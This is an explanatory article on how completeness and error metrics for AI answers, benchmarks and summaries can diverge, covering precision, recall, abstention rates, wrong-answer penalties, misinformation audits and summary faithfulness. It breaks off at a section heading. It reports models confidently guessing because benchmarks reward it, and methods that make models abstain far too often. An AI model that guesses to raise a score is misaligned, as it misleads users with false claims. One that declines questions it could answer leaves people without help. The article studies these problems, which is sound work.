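# When AI systems score higher on completeness but errors and harm do not fall

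## What do coverage metrics and harm metrics measure?

When an AI system produces long output, such as a chatbot's answer to a medical question or a program from a coding assistant, researchers and companies can score it in two different ways. They can measure how complete it is by counting the expected facts it includes, the tests a program passes, or the questions that get an answer at all. They can also count what is wrong with it, such as invented facts, security holes, or advice that could hurt someone. Completeness and accuracy often improve together, but in factual question answering, summarization, programming, medicine and law, researchers have also reported cases where outputs became more complete without errors becoming rarer.

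A *coverage metric* is a score that rises with the share of required content, tests or questions that an output deals with. A *harm metric* is a count or rate of errors in an output, sometimes with *severity weighting*, which gives more weight to errors that could do more damage. Both names are descriptive labels rather than standard terms, and papers use others, such as recall, completeness, pass rate and hallucination rate. *Divergence* means that coverage improves between two systems, versions or settings while the harm metric stays flat or worsens. Most harm metrics measure only errors in the output, not whether those errors led to actual harm, such as a patient taking the wrong dose.

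### How a long answer becomes a number

Short answers are easy to sort into right answers, wrong answers and *abstentions*, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses these three categories. A page of prose is harder to sort because it mixes true and false statements, often in one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found such a mixture in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in *FActScore*.

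Their remedy was to cut the text finer. They asked language models for short biographies, set aside the replies that abstained, and had annotators split each remaining biography into *claims*, each a short sentence with one piece of information. Other annotators then looked for each claim in English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. ChatGPT's biographies held about 35 claims on average, and 58% of the claims had support. That percentage is *precision*, which pairs with *recall* and with a combined score called *F1*:

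- precision = supported claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer
- recall = required facts that the answer contains ÷ all required facts
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is a coverage metric, and one minus precision, the share of claims that fail the check, is a harm metric. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. For example, precision of 1.0 and recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.55.

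If precision is the only metric, a system can score well by saying little. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside precision. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate in every sentence but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

Recall would catch that gap, but someone first has to decide what the answer should contain. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) retrieve documents on the question and have a language model extract facts from them. The model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and salience to the topic, and the highest-rated facts become the required list. A weighted version of recall adds up the importance of the covered facts instead of counting them, so omitting a birthplace lowers the score less than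 omitting a coronation.

The last step is to check whether the answer covers each required fact. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) splits the answer into facts, shortlists those that resemble the required fact in wording or meaning, and asks a model whether anything on the shortlist entails it. For example, "Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker" is on the right topic but does not entail that he directed *Inception*.

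An unsupported claim counted in any of these figures may still be true. Jafari and colleagues separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it merely fails to support, and the unsupported claims were the largest group for every model they tested. *Hallucination* usually means content stated as fact that is either false or not supported by the given source.

Precision also depends on how a splitter divides the text into claims. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran two existing splitters on two sentences about France's location and its 2026 population excluding overseas departments. One splitter produced four claims and the other two. If the year had been wrong, three of the first splitter's four claims would still have been correct, but only one of the second's two. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) likewise reports different precision scores for the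 same biographies under different splitting methods. Misstatements by the splitters do not explain these differences. In a manual check of 410 claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found only one that misstated the original response. Splitters can be faithful to the text and still disagree about where one claim ends, so precision figures from different splitters are not comparable.

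### One answer, expanded

Suppose a patient asks about a new blood-thinning drug, and doctors agree on ten facts that a good answer must contain. A model gives six of them and one false claim, a wrong approval date. When asked for more detail, it gives nine of the ten but also makes three false claims: the same wrong date, a wrong tablet colour, and a statement that ibuprofen is safe to take with the drug, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Neither answer contains anything else.

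| | Short answer | Expanded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts present | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False claims | 1 | 3 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 6/7 = 0.86 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The expanded answer has 50% higher recall and a higher F1 score than the short answer, but it makes three times as many false claims. The short answer omits four facts and makes one false claim, while the expanded answer omits one fact and makes three false claims. F1 rises because it counts both kinds of error equally, and the total falls from five to four. Whether the patient is better off depends on which facts were missing and which claims were false, which F1 does not measure.

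### Errors per what?

The same pair of answers yields several error rates. The share of claims that are wrong rises from 14% to 25%, and the number of errors per answer rises from one to three. The share of answers with at least one error stays at 100%, because both answers contain errors. The share with at least one serious error rises from 0% to 100%, because of the ibuprofen error.

The error rate per claim can also fall while the number of false claims rises. If the expanded answer included twelve more true statements, none of them on the doctors' list, it would have 24 claims, of which 3 are false. The error rate per claim would be 12.5%, lower than in the short answer, but the patient would still read three times as many false claims.

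Longer answers can raise the share of answers that contain an error, even if the model is just as accurate on each claim. If each claim has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 7 claims has a 25% chance of containing at least one error and an answer with 12 claims has a 39% chance. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of legal research tools, gives length as part of the reason Westlaw's tool, which wrote the longest answers, also had the most answers with a hallucination.

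The choice of unit can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, reports several units for the same responses. A slightly smaller share of claims were incorrect for the reasoning model o3 than for GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but slightly more of o3's responses had at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%). o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8). The gaps are too small to be strong evidence that either model is better.

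The share of answers that contain errors also does not show how many errors each answer contains. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small test of document-based questions, found hallucinations in 40% of answers from each of ChatGPT and Gemini. Gemini's faulty answers averaged four hallucinations each and ChatGPT's averaged 1.5, or 1.6 and 0.6 per answer across all answers.

A hallucination rate also depends on its denominator. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that keep a memory of a patient's history, counts refusals as incorrect responses and defines the hallucination rate as the share of incorrect responses in which the model gave an answer. A system that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30 has a rate of 10 in 40, or 25%. If it improves to 90 right, 8 wrong and 2 refused, it gives fewer wrong answers, but its rate rises to 8 in 10, or 80%. This definition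 is reasonable for measuring how a system behaves when it cannot answer, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers reach a patient.

### Omission, commission and the rubric

An *error of commission* is including something wrong or damaging, like the ibuprofen advice. An *error of omission* is leaving out something whose absence can do damage, such as failing to tell the same patient which symptoms of bleeding need urgent care. The two kinds of metric overlap because coverage metrics detect omissions, so where omissions are the main danger, better coverage reduces harm.

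Many evaluations put both kinds of error into a *rubric*, a list of criteria, each worth points, against which a grader marks the answer. An answer meets a *presence criterion* by including something ("advises the patient to call a doctor about unusual bruising") and an *absence criterion* by being correct or avoiding something ("does not recommend ibuprofen"). A rubric total therefore combines coverage and harm, and the balance depends on the mix of criteria and their points. HealthBench, a widely used medical test from OpenAI, has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy positive criteria, and adjusts its HealthBench scores for length.

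A total score is easier to interpret when deductions for hallucinations and omissions are kept separate. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a set of 15 questions for coding assistants, subtracts points separately for each and penalizes hallucinations more heavily. OpenAI's o3 was among the best performers overall, though it hallucinated in 10 of its 15 answers. Several models that hallucinated in only 7 answers scored lower, mostly because of omissions.

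Few of these evaluations could run at scale with human graders, so most use a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. How reliable these judges are varies a lot with the task. Ardestani and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three model judges agreed closely with the human majority on whether a generated fact matches a required one (a kappa of 0.85 or more, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 75% agreement between its judge and human checkers on whether a claim is true, and says the judge tended to be better than the humans at finding errors.

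*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 instances that an automatic verifier had flagged in answers about European heart-disease guidelines. Only 284 were true hallucinations. Another 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and the rest came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. A verifier that wrongly flags a constant share of claims will wrongly flag more of them in longer answers, so more complete answers could appear to contain more errors even when they do not.

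### Three findings that are easy to confuse

People who say that higher coverage does not come with less harm may be describing a change over time, a weak correlation across systems, or the effect of one intervention, each of which requires different evidence.

A *change over time* compares an older version with a newer one on the same test, scored the same way. In OpenAI's August 2025 chart, incorrect claims fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking, while correct claims per response fell from 7.7 to 7.2. The number of correct claims is only a rough stand-in for coverage, since the chart isn't based on a list of required facts. Such comparisons can show whether divergence happened between two releases, but not why, because a new release usually changes the training data, the training method and the typical answer length all at once. The results also depend on the set-up.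 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, at maximum reasoning effort and with search enabled. The system card for the same release, which counts incorrect claims and responses with a major error, rates the model as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors.

A *weak correlation across systems* means that, at a given time, a system's coverage is a poor predictor of its errors. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall of six models (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini's recall was within two points of that, and its precision was the highest of the six. Models with high coverage could therefore have either low or high precision.

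*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) shows the opposite mismatch, high precision with low coverage, in explanations of Formula 1 race strategy, where timing data supply a full list of the facts an explanation should mention. In Portuguese, the most precise of the large commercial and open models, grok-4.3, covered only 46% of those facts and had the lowest F1 score, which combines precision and coverage. Results like these are a good reason not to read a coverage ranking as a safety ranking, but they don't show whether systems are getting worse. Every model in the table could be succeeded by one that is better on both measures, and the correlation between the measures could still be just as weak.

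To measure a *before-and-after effect of one intervention*, researchers keep the model fixed and change one thing. This is the only one of the three that can isolate a cause. When Santillana told five models to state every fact that the data supported, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, although the instruction should have raised it. Recall improved in only two of the five models, while precision held steady or rose slightly in all five. In a separate trial, a program checked GPT-5.4-mini's explanations against the race data and sent back both the contradicted claims and the missing facts for revision. Precision rose from 0.64 to 0.88. The same program also did the scoring, which inflates the result, and an effect on one model explaining pit stops may not carry over to another model explaining a drug.

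## Do models that attempt more questions give more wrong answers?

Short factual questions are the simplest place to check whether errors fall as scores rise, because each reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Out of all the questions asked, the *attempt rate* is the share that a model answers, *accuracy* is the share that it gets right, and the *error rate* is the share that it gets wrong. If a model starts answering questions that it used to decline, some of the new answers will be right and some will be wrong, so accuracy and the error rate can rise together.

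Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer the other 50. Its developer then trains it to answer every question, without teaching it any new facts, and one in five of the new answers is right. The model now gets 55 right and 45 wrong. Its accuracy has risen by ten percentage points, but it gives nine times as many wrong answers.

More attempts need not mean more errors, because a model can also attempt more questions as a result of knowing more. Real systems have gone both ways. OpenAI gives a stark example from SimpleQA, its test of about four thousand short factual questions:

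| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

For every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini and gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. That puts o4-mini two points ahead on accuracy, but only 24% of the answers it gave were right, against 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Since gpt-5-thinking-mini is the newer of the two, OpenAI's newer models do not always attempt more questions. Among earlier models, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend longer reasoning, declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

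### Bigger models, bolder answers

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported that early models often avoided questions, while larger models with more training to follow instructions were much more likely to give answers that looked sensible but were wrong. When a model avoids a question, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the larger models tended to do better on difficult tasks while becoming less reliable on simpler ones. According to the summary *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, human supervisors frequently overlooked wrong answers to difficult questions.

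Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models too recent to be included in the paper. They call these examples anecdotal, so the collection shows that the behaviour persisted in 2024 but not how common it was.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini provides a clearer case. It compares o3 with the older o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of publicly available facts about people. Accuracy rose from 47% with o1 to 59% with o3, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 16% to 33%. OpenAI says o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones.

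The figures fit that description if both are shares of all questions. The remainder on PersonQA, presumably mostly abstentions, then shrinks from 37% for o1 to 8% for o3, while right answers rise by 12 points and wrong ones by 17. The difference between the models was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 had 49% right and 51% hallucinated, against 47% and 44% for o1. But attempting more questions doesn't explain every result in the card. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures of both tests, and OpenAI attributes its PersonQA result to smaller models knowing less about the world.

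PersonQA is an internal test, and Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, couldn't find any further details of how it works. He thought the doubling was interesting but wasn't sure it deserved dozens of headlines. OpenAI said more research was needed to find the cause.

### Why guessing pays

Five months later, Adam Kalai and three co-authors offered an explanation in OpenAI's paper on hallucination. In the first stage of training, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model that has seen the date once or never has little basis for an answer. They show mathematically that such a model should make errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at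 least 20% of birthday facts.

Developers could use later training to teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On such a benchmark, a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. If two models know the same facts, the one that always guesses will therefore outscore the one that admits uncertainty.

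Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The test-setter picks a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect this score from answering:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*). The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*. So the model does best by answering exactly when its confidence is above the threshold.

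With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. With *t* = 0, there is no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading, so any guess with some chance of success is worth making.

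A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the SimpleQA ranking above. Compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini, o4-mini gives 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, so any penalty above 2/49, or about 0.04 points per error, puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. At a full point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. Both would have scored higher by abstaining from every question, although this comparison is slightly unfair because neither model's instructions mentioned a penalty.

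The algebra is correct, but it only shows which behaviour earns the most points. Whether models guess because developers pursued those points is an empirical question, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The rule also penalises a wrong birthday as much as a wrong drug dose. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds no answer.

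### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, built a benchmark along these lines. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no web search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A model judge sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The benchmark then reports three numbers:

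- accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The net score deducts one point per error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025.

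Like the MedMemoryBench rate in the previous section, this hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the rate multiplied by one minus accuracy. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a rate of 26%, so it got about 22% wrong. GPT-5's shares of right and wrong answers were both more than twice those of Claude 4.5 Haiku.

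For a while, high accuracy still came with frequent guessing. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's model took first place in late 2025 by beating the previous best accuracy by 14 points, while hallucination rates stayed high. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that by September 2026 the hallucination rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with a modest gain in accuracy. Because accuracy rose and this rate fell, the share of all questions answered wrongly must have fallen too.

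Anthropic's models improved in a different way. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43 on the question set in use around September, which implies that it answered about 24% of questions wrong. In October, Artificial Analysis released a harder version, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, that left out the questions most models could already answer. Fable 5.2 led that version in early December with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies about 12% wrong answers. Both models attempted about 91% of the questions, so Fable 5.2 evidently halved the error rate by knowing more.

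Fable 5.2 got 12% of all questions wrong, a smaller share than Claude 4.5 Haiku did in 2025. But it failed to answer only 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate works out at roughly 57% (12 of 21), more than double Haiku's 26%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates in December, 4% each, at particular effort settings. At that rate, a model answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%. Small models can do well on this measure because they need only recognize that they don't know the answer. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no Māori can simply say so, while a model with some has to judge whether it has enough to answer. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate and still be of little use.

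### Chatbots and false news

The benchmarks above mostly test models without web access. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests the chatbots people use by asking them about false claims circulating online at the time. Its analysts record whether each reply debunks the claim, repeats it, or gives no real answer. A reply that repeats the claim with only a caution still counts as repeating it.

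NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31% to 0%, and repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. Debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%, which the headline leaves out. NewsGuard acknowledges the improvement in its press release by noting that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if non-responses count as failures. The 31-point drop in non-responses corresponds to a 14-point rise in debunks and a 17-point rise in repeated falsehoods, nearly the same split as between o1 and o3 on PersonQA.

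NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff", but developers changed two things at once. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), they made chatbots decline less often and gave them access to the web, where they could pick up false stories. The audit cannot separate the two effects. Some chatbots also answered every question without a high error rate. None of the ten declined in August 2025, yet Euronews (2025) reports that the share of answers with a false claim ranged from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 57% for Inflection's Pi.

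The "doubling" also depends heavily on the choice of months. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the results of the first audit, and NewsGuard published those for June and July 2025:

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
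| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Non-responses fell steadily after August 2024, but the rise in falsehoods was uneven. Chatbots repeated fewer false claims in July 2025 than in the first audit, and had far fewer non-responses. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each audit uses new claims and tests each chatbot on only 30 answers (ten claims, each with three styles of prompt). Claude's 10%, for example, is three answers. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* reported a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026, but its public summary doesn't give a rate.

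Besides neutral questions, NewsGuard uses leading questions that assume the false claim is true, and prompts like those a propagandist might write. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* acknowledges that some observers also object to the leading and propagandist prompts. The audits are a stress test, so the 35% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary users receive false news. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data for building guardrails into AI models.

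A joint test with the broadcaster NPR in July 2026, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), left out the propagandist prompts. Researchers asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them less often than conventional search results did. Google still called the queries "rare" and unrepresentative, and said many of the responses counted as failures contained useful context and links.

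Answering fewer questions reduces errors only if a system skips the ones it would get wrong. In NPR's test of the AI summaries that appear above search results, the system that answered less often did worse. Google's summaries appeared for all but three of the 30 queries and mostly debunked the story, while Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk it.

### Abstaining too much

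Training can make a model abstain too often. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making small and mid-sized models decline trivia questions they would get wrong. Knowledge probing trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency takes several answers to the same question and abstains if they disagree. The paper's own method, VeriFY, trains the model to answer, generate a related checking question, answer the original question again, and abstain if its two answers conflict. The training skips the wrong answers in its examples so that the model learns the checking routine without learning the errors.

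The results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, show how much the choice matters. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures using the penalties for thresholds of 50% and 75%.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score, 1 point off per error | Score, 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5% | 40.5% | 4.0% | 15.0 | −66.0 |
| Knowledge probing | 33.5% | 5.7% | 60.8% | 27.8 | 16.4 |
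| Self-consistency | 14.8% | 1.7% | 83.4% | 13.1 | 9.7 |
| VeriFY (one variant) | 50.0% | 13.7% | 36.3% | 36.3 | 8.9 |

Self-consistency nearly eliminated errors by leaving five in six questions unanswered, but the original model had correctly answered almost half of the unanswered questions. The loss of correct answers varies by model. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, self-consistency reduced wrong answers from 22.0% to 11.3%, while correct answers fell by only three percentage points.

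Which version of Qwen scores highest depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. VeriFY leads when the penalty is one point, and knowledge probing leads when it is three. When it is nine, the penalty for a 90% threshold, self-consistency leads with −0.5, which is lower than the 0 a model would score by never answering.

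## Do fuller summaries contain more errors?

The evidence on whether fuller summaries contain more errors is mixed. A summary can avoid errors by leaving things out, as a model can by abstaining, and each added detail is another chance to misstate the source. In one experiment, revising summaries to fill their gaps made them less accurate for one type of document and more accurate for others. Changes to a model's instructions have sometimes reduced both omissions and inventions at once.

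Summaries are easier to check than free-standing answers because a checker can compare each statement with the source. A *faithful* summary contains only what the source supports.

### High scores for false sentences

For years, the standard automatic scores for summaries did not compare them with the source text. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of scores that count the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with reference summaries written by people. The "RO" in the name stands for "recall-oriented", and the simplest score is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the system's summary. If the reference is "The mayor opened the new bridge on Monday" and a system writes "The mayor closed the new bridge on Monday", the summary matches seven of the eight words. ROUGE is therefore a rough measure of coverage that can miss serious errors. Researchers often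 report an F1 version, which also penalizes extra words.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured errors that ROUGE scores do not reflect. Trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked any words the article did not support. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". It scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with a reference summary. The best system's average was 38.4.

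| Summaries by | Average ROUGE-1 | Summaries with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 30.0 | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 38.4 | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | (reference) | 76.9% |

In the first three rows, unsupported content becomes more common as ROUGE rises, but the differences in ROUGE between those systems were not statistically significant. Comparing TranS2S with BertS2S is more informative because they have similar designs. BertS2S started from a model already trained on a large body of general text, and it did better on both measures. Across individual summaries, though, ROUGE correlated only weakly with faithfulness, at 0.20 at most.

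The journalists' summaries contained unsupported content about as often as the systems' did. Each journalist's summary was the opening sentence of the article, which often included facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed these facts were true, whereas over 90% of the information the systems added from outside the article was wrong. Scoring systems by how closely they match the journalists' summaries can reward guesswork. The rest of the Goldsmith article never gave the year of the election, but the journalist's summary did, so a system that guessed "2016" gained a matching word.

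Maynez and colleagues also tried choosing summaries for faithfulness. For each article, a classifier compared the four systems' summaries and picked the one the article was most likely to entail. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for BertS2S to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Part of that fall was unavoidable because three of the four candidates came from weaker systems. After further training on the annotators' labels, the classifier reached 31.7% with a ROUGE-1 of 37.3, so the gain in faithfulness did not require most of the loss in ROUGE.

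A summary can stay faithful by copying the source, and *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) reports that summaries sharing fewer words with the source were more likely to be unfaithful. The paper also offers a check that does not depend on wording. A program writes questions that the summary answers, looks for the answers in the source, and treats a mismatch between the two sets of answers as a sign of an error.

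### Revising summaries to fill the gaps

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses question answering to measure a summary's coverage and its consistency with the source. For coverage, a language model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document's key points and tries to answer them from the summary alone. For consistency, it writes 4 to 10 questions from the summary, answers them from the document, and compares each answer with the summary's. Each comparison gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, and any score of 0.6 or less counts as zero.

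- coverage = document questions that the summary can answer ÷ all document questions
- consistency = total of the similarity scores above 0.6 ÷ all summary questions

For example, if five pairs of answers have similarities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the last pair fails and counts as zero, so consistency is 3.4 ÷ 5 = 0.68. This does not mean that 68% of the summary is true, because three of the four passing answers lost points for wording, as the main trials measured similarity by shared words. Because the number of questions is capped at ten, a long summary is also checked less thoroughly than a short one.

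The same questions then guide revision. If coverage is too low, the model receives the questions that its summary failed to answer, with an instruction to add the missing information accurately. If coverage is acceptable but consistency is too low, the model receives the correct answers to the questions it got wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on five sets of documents:

| Documents | Coverage, before and after | Consistency, before and after |
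|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.549 → 0.767 | 0.820 → 0.875 |
| CNN news | 0.632 → 0.737 | 0.757 → 0.807 |
| Daily Mail news | 0.644 → 0.701 | 0.785 → 0.786 |
| PubMed papers | 0.535 → 0.725 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| arXiv papers | 0.532 → 0.586 | 0.778 → 0.732 |

Only the arXiv summaries gained coverage but lost consistency, although consistency barely changed for the Daily Mail. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the documents. They argue that when a model searches a long paper for missing material, it may bring back passages that don't belong in that context. The arXiv papers were nearly three times as long as the patent texts, which fits this explanation. But if adding content were enough to cause errors, the patent summaries should have lost the most consistency. Instead, their consistency improved, even though their coverage rose four times as much as that of the arXiv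 summaries.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at the weak summaries separately. For arXiv summaries that started with low coverage, revision raised coverage from 0.366 to 0.604 but still lowered consistency from 0.748 to 0.708. For those that started with low consistency, revision raised coverage from 0.467 to 0.586 and consistency from 0.538 to 0.691. Both scores also rose for the low-consistency summaries in the other four sets.

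One reason is that an inconsistent summary has errors to fix, and the feedback supplies the right answers. An already accurate summary has little to gain from another rewrite and can pick up new errors. If the overall arXiv average comes from the same revisions, consistency must have fallen by more than the average of 0.046 among the summaries that started out more consistent. Nguyen and colleagues recommend revising only summaries that score below a threshold and fixing consistency before coverage, although their own procedure fixes coverage first.

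Chance probably explains some of the improvement too. With at most ten questions per summary, some summaries score badly because of which questions the model happened to write, and new questions would raise their scores without any revision. New questions would also lower the scores of summaries that had done well by luck. Scoring unrevised summaries again with new questions would show how large this effect is, but the paper reports no such test.

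The scores are imperfect. Human evaluators judged that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. The consistency score's ranking of systems correlated moderately with human judgements on the arXiv papers (0.46), but the correlation was only 0.12 on government reports. The same kind of score both guided the revisions and measured their success, which favours the method, so it is more notable that consistency still fell on the arXiv papers.

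### Asking for everything

A simpler way to get a fuller text is to ask for one, but doing so lowered average recall in Santillana's test of Formula 1 explanations. Most of the drop came from one model:

| Model | Recall, neutral prompt | Recall, "state everything" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
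| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Without grok-4.3, the average would have fallen only from about 0.55 to 0.52. The two models that improved had initially covered the least.

Grok-4.3's fall from 0.84 to 0.27 may be partly a scoring error. Santillana warns that when the scoring service was overloaded, failed extractions could count as zero coverage, and that this reversed a ranking until he scored the outputs again. He does not connect the problem to grok-4.3's result, but the fall is large enough to deserve a second check.

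The same study has a clearer example of fuller text containing more errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote longer explanations in Portuguese than in English, averaging 11.7 claims instead of 8.2. Recall was higher in Portuguese (0.84, compared with 0.73 in English), but precision was lower (0.82, compared with 0.90). That works out to about 2.2 unsupported claims per explanation in Portuguese and 0.8 in English. But gpt-5.4-mini had higher recall and precision in Portuguese than in English, so the pattern did not hold for every model.

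A summary can also cover more without being longer. Santillana trained several small models on explanations built from templates, and they covered about 97% of the required facts with only 5.6 claims per explanation. About 99% of their claims were correct. These models had learned which facts the test required, so they would probably do worse on other material. Still, by selecting the right facts, they covered more than Claude did with about half as many claims.

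### Notes from the doctor's office

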